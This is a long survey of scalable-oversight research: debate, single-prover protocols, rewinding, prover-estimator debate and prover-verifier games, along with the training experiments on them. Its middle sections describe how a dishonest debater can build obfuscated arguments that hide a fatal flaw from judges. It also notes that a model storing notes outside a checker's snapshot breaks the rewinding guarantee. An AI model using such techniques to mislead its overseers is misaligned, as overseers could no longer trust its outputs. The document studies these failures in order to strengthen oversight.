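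The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can choose among at most about 2^ℓ places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Choosing places at random and accepting some risk of error can reduce this number by at most about three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is too optimistic in general, because 20 is the minimum and the upper limit depends on the size of the judge's original checking procedure. If that procedure uses n² gates, the formula gives 43 queries for the same input. That number is still tiny, and it grows very slowly.

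A query here means reading one bit, not asking an expert a question. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open how questions about human values would change the total number of queries. They also ask whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern.

### Objections to debate's assumptions

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions the assumptions behind these results. Debate needs two models with equal abilities and proper incentives to oppose each other, and one of them has to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues are especially concerned about truthfulness, because it depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

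A developer doesn't need to know in advance which debater is truthful, and the zero-sum reward gives each a reason to expose the other. But the objection still applies if both models overlook the bad clause or prefer to leave it in the contract, because Bob then names nothing useful and the judge accepts Alice's report. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a protocol in which a single untrusted prover can prove the result of a task that consults an oracle.

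### Why one prover cannot always be enough

No such protocol can save oracle queries on every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer whenever that query is repeated. For some computations of t steps, the number of oracle queries the checker makes must grow in proportion to t, much as it would if the checker did the whole computation alone. This holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds and a cheating prover has limited computing power.

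The proof compares two oracles that differ in one answer, on which the result depends. A checker that looks at a small share of the answers will probably miss the difference. A dishonest prover can pretend that this answer is reversed and send the same messages an honest prover would send with the other oracle. If the checker would accept the honest prover, it will probably accept the dishonest one too.

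Suppose the checker asks a lawyer about 300 of the contract's 10,000 clauses, chosen at random. If one bad clause decides the outcome, the checker has a 3% chance of finding it. If at least 1% of the clauses have to be bad to change the outcome, the chance that all 300 checks miss them is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the checker finds one about 95% of the time.

| Clauses checked at random | Chance of finding the only bad clause | Chance of finding at least one of 100 bad clauses |
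|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 95% |
| 600 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 9,500 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Bob is decisive in the first case because he knows where to look. The result by Barbara and colleagues still leaves some room for a single prover, because human judgement is not random. A checker who knows of some structure in the task or the oracle may be able to use it, and Chen and colleagues found two kinds of structure that help.

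### Robust computations

The first kind is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover who reports a false result must therefore give false answers to more than that fraction of the questions, so random checks will probably find one. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the length of the computation. For example, when ε is 1%, 300 checks work about as well for a million clauses as for 10,000.

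Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single human answer means little. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Their own example of a legal contract shows the limits of this suggestion. Asking five people about each clause protects against one person's mistake, but if only one clause is bad, only five of the 50,000 answers concern it, so random checks are no more likely to find it than before. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas, and a task in which one comma can matter that much isn't robust. The assumption is more plausible for an overall assessment, such as whether most of the evidence supports a conclusion. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic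 oversight tasks are robust.

### What the full protocol adds to spot checks

Spot checks alone would not make even a robust task safe. A prover could answer truthfully about whichever clauses the checker picked while basing the reported result on different answers. The most efficient protocol by Chen and colleagues for robust tasks prevents this:

1. The prover does the whole task and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It then sends the checker a short fingerprint of this record, computed with a hash tree. The prover can later reveal single entries, but can't change them without breaking the cryptography.
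2. The prover proves that the recorded answers lead to the reported result. It uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which lets the checker verify this without repeating the computation.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle whether each answer is right.

The protocol works only if the prover fixes all the answers before learning which ones the checker will test. With ε = 1%, the checker tests 200 entries, and a record with more than 1% false answers escapes detection less than 14% of the time. The checker can run the protocol again to reduce this risk.

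The protocol protects only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions for robust tasks that hold against unlimited provers. These need much more work from the checker, and even more if later questions to the oracle depend on earlier answers.

### Oracles that follow a polynomial

In the second case, the task doesn't have to be robust, but the oracle's answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial. The checker then needs only one oracle query. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions and the other all the answers. The checker picks a random point, asks for both values there, and queries the oracle to test whether the answer value is correct for the question value. As in Shamir's method, two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so even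 a single false answer makes the prover's answer value differ from the oracle's at almost every point.

Any database can be turned into such an oracle by finding a polynomial that passes through all its entries. But the checker has to query points between and beyond the real entries. The value at such a point can depend on the whole database, so someone trustworthy has to compute it. Humans can't give answers at these points. Chen and colleagues see this result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which would cover more realistic cases.

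### Rewinding the prover

The protocols for robust tasks still require much more work from the checker than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reduces that work by using the checker's control over the prover. Once the prover has worked out its answers, the checker saves a snapshot of it, asks one question, restores the snapshot and asks the next. The prover can't adapt an answer to earlier questions because it has no memory of them. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and the protocol holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

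Avoiding cryptography may become more valuable as AI improves. The researchers cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain search problems are.

The experiments tested the protocol on circuits with between 256 and about 67 million oracle queries. The oracle was the same kind of digit classifier that judged the 2018 debates about handwritten digits. The checker needed a median of about 76 queries, and the chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. However, the protocol was faster than doing the whole computation only for circuits with at least about seven million queries. If 1% of the answers were false, 76 random checks would find a false one only about half the time, so the circuits must have been much more robust than the contract.

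The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind. A developer would have to rule this out for any model that can write files or contact other systems.

| Protocol | Provers | Main requirement | Oracle queries by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent human answers | Two | One debater finds and reports the error | At most 1 |
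| Chen and colleagues, robust task | One | A false result needs more than a share ε of false answers | 2/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | One | The oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 |
| Rewinding | One | Robust task, and no memory outside the snapshot | In proportion to 1/ε |

### What the theorems leave out

All these protocols rely on the oracle to define the right answer. If lawyers consistently overlook a certain kind of harmful clause, that clause is acceptable under this definition, and adding provers will not help. The probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among people but not for mistakes that most of them share. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate could work if the oracle gave wrong answers to some questions. They also note that developers usually train a model to imitate human judgement from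 a limited number of examples, which adds errors.

The theorems for debate also make strong assumptions about the debaters. In the 2023 protocols, an honest debater must predict human answers very accurately on any question that comes up. A learned model may do this well for ordinary clauses but badly for the unusual ones that matter most. If Bob does not recognise clause 7,214 as harmful, he will not point it out to the judge.

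The single-prover protocols don't need an honest opponent, but they require a checker that has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks people don't know how to do. It is also unclear how a developer would describe much of a language model's work as a circuit. The rewinding experiment used a small image classifier as the oracle and did not involve training a prover.

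None of the theorems shows that training will find the strategies they describe, and in Guan and Hou's experiments it did not reliably do so. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a debater who argues for the correct answer can expect a higher reward, which they take as a justification for self-play. But a model can only learn from strategies it has tried. A model that can't yet recognise bad clauses may learn to name whichever clause sounds worst, and may keep doing so if the judge makes mistakes.

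## Can a long argument with a hidden flaw defeat both designs?

Debate works on the contract because Bob can find the bad clause. In other cases neither debater can find the mistake, though both know there is one. Researchers call a long argument with such a flaw an obfuscated argument, and it can defeat debate in its original form. Its effect on prover–verifier games is harder to judge because nobody seems to have tested it there.

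### How human debaters ran into the problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions were physics problems about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but probably could not answer the question alone.

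At first, dishonest debaters won in simpler ways, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims and then debate one of them in more detail. Others used ambiguous wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy can't tailor its answer because it doesn't know where the debate went next.

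Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could present a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best move in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and they did so for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so it is uncertain how well hidden the errors were.

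### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how a debater could build such an argument. To defend an answer that may be false, the debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

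A version in formal logic makes it clear why nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F, so they can't both be true. The mistake is in the first claim if A is false and in the second if A is true. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows where the mistake is. Alice can then split each claim again with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

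The best-known example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob correctly answers that it does. He runs a fast test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and he proves that the test works. Alice picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

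Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't reliably say which. If he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number, which is far beyond his ability. He can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about Bob's proof, which also has several parts.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring, so Alice should be able to point to any mistake in his proof. They found the physics arguments harder to discredit because the honest and dishonest ones looked alike.

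### What the judge sees

Suppose a judge must decide between Alice, who presents a 1,024-step argument, and Bob, who objects to it. Either may be lying.

| | Alice's conclusion is true | Alice's conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | A mistake is unlikely | A mistake is unlikely |
| What Bob says | There is a mistake, but he can't find it | There is a mistake, but he can't find it |
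| What the judge finds in a randomly chosen step | No mistake | No mistake, 1,023 times out of 1,024 |

A simple rule for deciding who wins won't help the judge. If Bob loses whenever he can't find the mistake, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If Bob wins just by claiming there is a mistake, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

The judge also can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments are often like this too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. Each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which is hard for a person. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are correct is about 29% (0.96³⁰).

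Bob's silence would be good evidence that Alice's argument is correct if the judge knew that Bob could find a mistake whenever there was one. But the debaters may know this only from experience, such as having solved many similar problems, and be unable to show it to the judge.

### Why recursive debate fails

The debate about counting primes was a recursive debate, in which Alice keeps splitting her claim and Bob chooses which part to dispute. It succeeded because Bob had unlimited computing power and always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong.

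With the obfuscated argument, Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake. He is right with probability ½ in each round, so over ten rounds he reaches the false claim in about one of every 1,024 debates. A dishonest Alice wins 99.9% of the time and an honest Alice wins every time, so training rewards them almost equally. Exposing the lie once would take about a thousand debates, which is as much work as checking every step.

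An AI debater could easily check 1,024 steps. The difficulty comes with arguments too long for either debater to write out, since 30 rounds of splitting produce over a billion claims. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step and Bob works through the task himself, so he can find the mistake. But recursive debate was supposed to handle longer arguments by letting the debaters explore a small part of an enormous tree of claims.

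Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, instead of everything in PSPACE. MA contains the problems where one written proof can convince a checker who may flip coins. It is close to NP, the class of problems that a single message from one prover can settle. Obfuscated arguments therefore remove most of the apparent theoretical advantage of a long exchange between two provers, though an opponent can still save the judge from reading the whole proof.

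*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible repair. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she claims to know it and gets it wrong. But Alice can admit she doesn't know, which counts against her original argument only if the judge is sure the two problems are equally hard. For some problems, Bob also can't construct a realistic example with a known answer. The researchers say they don't know how to make this protocol work.

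### Prover–estimator debate

A more successful approach no longer asks Bob to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol in which Alice, the prover, splits claims and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which works roughly like this:

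1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply about the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
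5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into eight subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each subclaim a ⅞ probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with the main claim being false.

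Alice now has to bet against one of these estimates. If she says that ⅞ is too low and a human then checks the subclaim, she will gain ⅛ seven times out of eight and lose ⅞ once. Her average gain is

⅞ × ⅛ − ⅛ × ⅞ = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by betting that ⅞ is too high. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is. If neither debater can find the mistake, Bob loses in recursive debate, but Alice loses here.

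### Two guarantees with different conditions

The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all eight subclaims are true, and Bob wrongly says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but each of his estimates for the subclaims is off by only ⅛, so Alice can gain at most ⅛ by exposing one of them. With 1,000 subclaims, she would gain only a thousandth, and her reward would be almost the same as if she had lied.

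An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, a stable argument satisfies

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. When a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, changing one at random overturns it, so ρ = q. A claim that most studies of a drug found it effective is more stable. If two thirds of the studies found it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

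The main theorem gives two guarantees for a debate with d levels of splitting:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

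Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice always lies, her average reward is at most η, however well she hides the mistake. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, rather than risk accepting false ones. A developer could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded.

The soundness guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The size of Bob's strategy grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This is about 134 million for nine subclaims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The theorem also proves that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't give Bob a way to find it. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run it. They leave it to ordinary training to find something similar. Soundness also holds only on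 average over many questions, not for each one.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### Barnes's objection and Irving's reply

In the comments on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes said that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The 2020 post was about how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and it did not rule out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both. Barnes also found "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title somewhat misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title but describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

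Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said the next step was more experiments with people and datasets designed to test for obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, questioned Barnes's conclusion. He argued that people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness should learn a lot from the result.

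Barnes's objection is sound for arguments that need every step to be right. These are unstable by definition, and the honest physics arguments from 2020 were largely of this kind. The disagreement is mainly about how many important questions also have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they don't know how often this happens, or whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

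Barnes gave some reasons for hope. The method of constructing obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But a model that learns a language only by reading it may translate well without having a short argument that its translation is right.

Mathematical proofs may need separate treatment because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

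### How far better rules can help

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this protocol and identifies a limit that better rules alone can't overcome. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too unstable. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

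Suppose Alice argues that a modelling assumption is justified if most of 99 papers support it, and claims that 66 do. If most of the 99 don't, then at least 17 of her 66 don't, so Bob has at least about a one in four chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, one mistake could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on such a narrow majority.

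If every split is this stable, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are false. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting (d = 3), that probability is at least 1 in 64, although the full argument has 970,299 final claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and Bob's best strategy no longer depends on what Alice does.

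The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement, without examining how that judgement works. For an argument that splits in two ten times and needs every part to be true, ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 1,024. To be right 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together would have to look up at least about 920 human answers. The protocol's rules can shift these lookups from the judge to Bob, but can't bring the total below that bound.

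### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou tested whether Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters could learn prover–estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human who judges the final subclaim. The estimator learned from these verdicts to give more accurate probabilities. The prover learned more slowly, by reinforcement learning, to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged.

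Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. In the main experiment, the 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from its starting model. Larger models did no better, and training the largest took four days for 120 rounds of updates. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

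Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and argue that small models are not the only cause. But their experiment can't separate these explanations. They list small models, short debates and a lack of training on how to split claims as limitations, and the verdicts at the end of each debate were unreliable. The prover also hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show where successful training would lead.

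The experiment is good evidence that this protocol is hard to train with small models. But Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and the training failed before a prover could learn to hide mistakes, so the results are not evidence that obfuscated arguments defeat the protocol. Guan and Hou also say that the results don't refute the theory.

### What changes with only one prover

No published study seems to examine obfuscated arguments in prover–verifier games directly, so we can only infer their effect there. The flaws in Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solutions became increasingly local, but GPT-4 could still find them, so they were a milder problem than a flaw that even the prover can't locate.

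The game should help because the prover has to write out the whole solution and the verifier reads all of it, so the argument can't be a tree with a billion branches that nobody expands. But a short solution can still contain a claim that nobody can check. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 takes only two sentences, and a verifier could easily read both without being able to tell which is false.

A checker who can examine only some of the steps is more likely to miss a flaw in a longer argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time. A trained verifier may do better by learning where mistakes usually occur, but this doesn't help with a well-made obfuscated argument, where the mistake is equally likely to be anywhere.

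A prover–verifier game has no opponent to search for the flaw. How much this matters depends on who is able to find it:

| Who can find the false step | Recursive debate | Prover–verifier game |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | The checker can reject the argument | The checker can reject the argument |
| A strong model, but not the checker | The opponent can point it out | The checker probably misses it, unless training has taught it to distrust such arguments |
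| Nobody | The opponent has to guess | The checker has to guess, unless training has taught it to distrust such arguments |

Debate has a clear advantage in the middle row. In the last row, an opponent is no better than a random check, and the prover–verifier game may do better than debate because of its labels.

### What labels can and can't teach

A ground-truth label shows that a conclusion is false even if nobody can find the mistake in the argument. Suppose a developer trains a prover and a verifier to judge whether large numbers are prime. The developer knows the answers because they made many of the numbers by multiplying primes. Whenever the sneaky prover argues that one of these products has no factor below X and none above X, the label marks the solution as wrong. The verifier can learn to reject this kind of argument without finding a factor.

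Rejecting the argument protects soundness but reduces completeness. The same argument is correct when the number really is prime, and a verifier that can't test the number itself can't distinguish that case from the one where the number isn't prime, so it has to accept both or reject both. A verifier that rejects both is in much the same position as the estimator who gives a whole argument a low probability without knowing which part is wrong.

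Rejection also gives the helpful prover a reason to find a better argument. For example, there are short, easily checked proofs that a number is prime. Similarly, prover–estimator debate should push an honest prover towards stable arguments. In both designs, this pressure doesn't help if the prover has no better argument.

Irving says that prover–estimator debate needs an estimator with the same knowledge as the prover, and that the guarantee would fail against a much stronger prover. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier is usually much weaker than the prover, and labels make up for this only during training. On unlabelled questions, a prover might use a kind of obfuscated argument that is new to the verifier, and there would be no opponent to object.

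### Two theories with similar conditions

Protocols that let the checker question a single prover have had almost the same limit as debate. Chen and colleagues' protocols and the one in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* both depend on robustness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that this kind of robustness is a special case of its own condition. If changing the result takes more than a share ε of wrong answers, then ρ is at most about 1/ε.

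Verifying a fragile argument therefore still takes a lot of work, even with an opponent. In the newest debate protocol, Bob mostly picks at random which subclaim to check, much as a checker with a single prover would. The remaining difference is that Alice can decide how to split each claim as she goes, while the single-prover protocols require an exact description of the computation at the start. Debate therefore better suits tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance.

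### Do short, legible solutions avoid the problem?

A developer could try to avoid obfuscated arguments by training the prover to write short, easily checked solutions, which should work when such solutions exist. In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader proposed something similar for debate. Both sides would write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, and each could then quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how they would run debates in practice, but that it covers only questions whose full argument is short enough to write down.

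The same limit should apply to prover–verifier games. Training for legibility can lead a prover to choose the clearest of several correct arguments, but it can't create a short argument where none exists. On such a question, a sound verifier has to reject the correct answer along with the wrong ones. These questions could account for part of the legibility tax, but the existing measurements can't show this because every problem in those experiments had a short solution.

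Barnes and Christiano expect that on many important questions, an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The confidence may come from long experience, and an explanation that doesn't use the expert's concepts may be far longer than the expert's reasoning.

Separating the solver from the translator, as in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, doesn't obviously change this. The faithful translator is prompted to give the same reasoning as the solver's working and explain every step clearly. This is reasonable for a word problem, where the working contains the argument. But if the solver recognised the answer from patterns in its training data, the working may contain no argument to translate. The translator would then have to invent one, and the verifier could receive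 a correct answer with a justification that the solver never used and nobody has checked.

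## What happened when one-sided and two-sided checking were tried on the same tasks?

Hammond and Adam-Day made the most direct comparison by training models under several protocols, including debate, on the same two tasks. They trained the verifier in every protocol, so their results compare different ways of arranging the conversation. Most other experiments compare debate with consultancy and don't train the judge.

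### Debate as a kind of prover–verifier game

Hammond and Adam-Day count a conversation as a prover–verifier game if it meets four conditions:

- The verifier who makes the final decision wants to give the right answer.
- The verifiers can't solve the problem without help.
- Any of the provers could solve it.
- The provers' goals differ at least partly from the verifiers' goals.

These conditions leave open how many provers there are, when each may speak and whether they are on the same side. A debate about the faulty search program therefore counts, as long as the judge wants the right verdict. The main protocols they compare are these:

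| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems the verifier can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | One | The prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | One helpful, one misleading | The verifier sees a message from one of them, without knowing which | MA |
| Debate | Two opponents | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Questioning one prover | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
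| Questioning two partners | Two on the same side | Many rounds, with each prover questioned separately | NEXP |

NEXP contains problems whose supporting evidence may be exponentially long. Two cooperating provers can agree on a story in advance but can't talk during the questioning, so the verifier can look for contradictions, as police do when they interview suspects separately. All these classes are defined for ideal players, so we can't use them to predict which protocol will do best in training.

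Anil and colleagues designed the one-message game, and Kirchner and colleagues later applied it to language models. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the result linking the game's verifier-first equilibria to complete and sound procedures requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim, which limits the game to problems in NP. If the verifier may act at random and make occasional mistakes, the result fails in both directions.

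A valid procedure may not be an equilibrium. In one example, the verifier accepts every true claim, and the prover's message gets one false claim accepted with probability 3/8. A more misleading message would raise that probability to 5/8. The procedure would still be valid, because the two error rates would add up to less than 1. But the prover has a reason to change its message, so the original pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

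An equilibrium may also fail to be valid. A valid procedure has to limit the error on every problem, but the players' losses are averages over all problems. The verifier may therefore make serious errors on rare problems if that helps it do well on a common one.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses for their own protocols by the worst case. The verifier minimises the sum of its largest error rates on correct and incorrect answers, ε_c + ε_s, and the prover minimises the difference, ε_c − ε_s. They prove that when the verifier moves first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems. In their experiments, however, they mostly used ordinary training methods, which do not target the worst case.

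### Matching graphs

The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points are the same graph with the points in a different order. Hammond and Adam-Day used small neural networks and gave the verifier fewer layers than the prover, which limited how well the verifier could do alone.

Verifiers trained to question a single prover learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while debate, the one-message game and questioning two partners brought no improvement. The benefit was clearest for verifiers that could not solve the task alone but could after learning to use the prover.

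The task explains most of this result, as Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge. A verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover finds a similar point, the networks probably match. The verifier can't use this method in the one-message game because it can't ask questions, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. The experiment shows that a verifier can gain a lot by asking questions, but it is weak evidence against having an opponent.

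### Checking programs

The second task is closer to the problem of overseeing a stronger model. Hammond and Adam-Day took two human-written solutions to each of 4,877 programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of each pair. The median change was seven characters long, and every altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o then played the provers, and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which had to accept or reject each program.

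After each round of training, the researchers fine-tuned each model to imitate the conversations in which it had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were the conversations that ended in the right verdict.

Every protocol did better than a verifier trained to check programs without a prover. Questioning one prover and questioning two partners improved accuracy the most, by about 11%. Debate gained less because its verifier rejected too many correct programs.

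Hammond and Adam-Day think this happened because a debater who wants a program rejected only has to point to one plausible bug, while the other has to defend every line. This asymmetry should make debate work, but a verifier who can't tell a real bug from an invented one may reject everything.

The training method then made the problem worse. Suppose half of 100 programs are correct and the verifier rejects 90% of all programs at random. It will give 50 right verdicts, of which 45 are rejections. If it learns to imitate its right verdicts, it will mostly learn to reject.

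To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of the training conversations at first, then steadily lowered that share to zero. This had only a small effect on the protocols' average accuracy, raising some and lowering others. It had a clearer effect on the worst errors, the test programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. The share of such programs fell under every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

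Errors that happen every time matter more than occasional ones because a model in training can learn to rely on them. The measure is still a weak test of soundness, since the verifier faced the provers it had trained with rather than new ones trained to defeat it.

The same correction made the verifier that worked alone much more accurate on average. The 11% gain therefore overstates the value of talking to a prover, because it was measured against a verifier that the original training method had held back.

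The results give some support to questioning a prover without an opponent, at least for average accuracy. But a change in the training data altered how debate compared with the other protocols, and the models are now old. The experiment also can't show how debate performs in its usual form, where the judge doesn't learn from labels.

### Consultancy without a trained judge

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats consultancy, where the judge may question the model, as an interactive proof with one prover. Consultancy then looks almost identical to Hammond and Adam-Day's protocol in which the verifier questioned a single prover, and that protocol did well on both tasks.

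The consultancy judge usually has no training against the consultant, whereas a trained verifier has already learned from labelled examples. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore evidence that an opponent helps an untrained judge, but it can't show whether an opponent helps more than training the judge would.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early comparison. It used nine sets of questions, including some on reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for answers, and four models of different strengths judged them. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them.

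Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate did less well against a judge who simply answered the question alone:

- When the judge could not see the article that a question was about, debate helped all but the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article helped more.
- When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no benefit. If the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after reading a debate than it did alone.

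When the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, judges in consultancy were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the model was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. This favours debate as a source of rewards, because rewarding wrong answers does more damage than failing to reward right ones.

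### How to measure a one-sided protocol

It is hard to choose a fair version of consultancy. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, debate has an advantage, because only in debate does the judge always hear the case for the right answer. The 2024 study acknowledges that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. If the consultant chooses its own answer, the result depends on how honest current models are.

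Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a judge who believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

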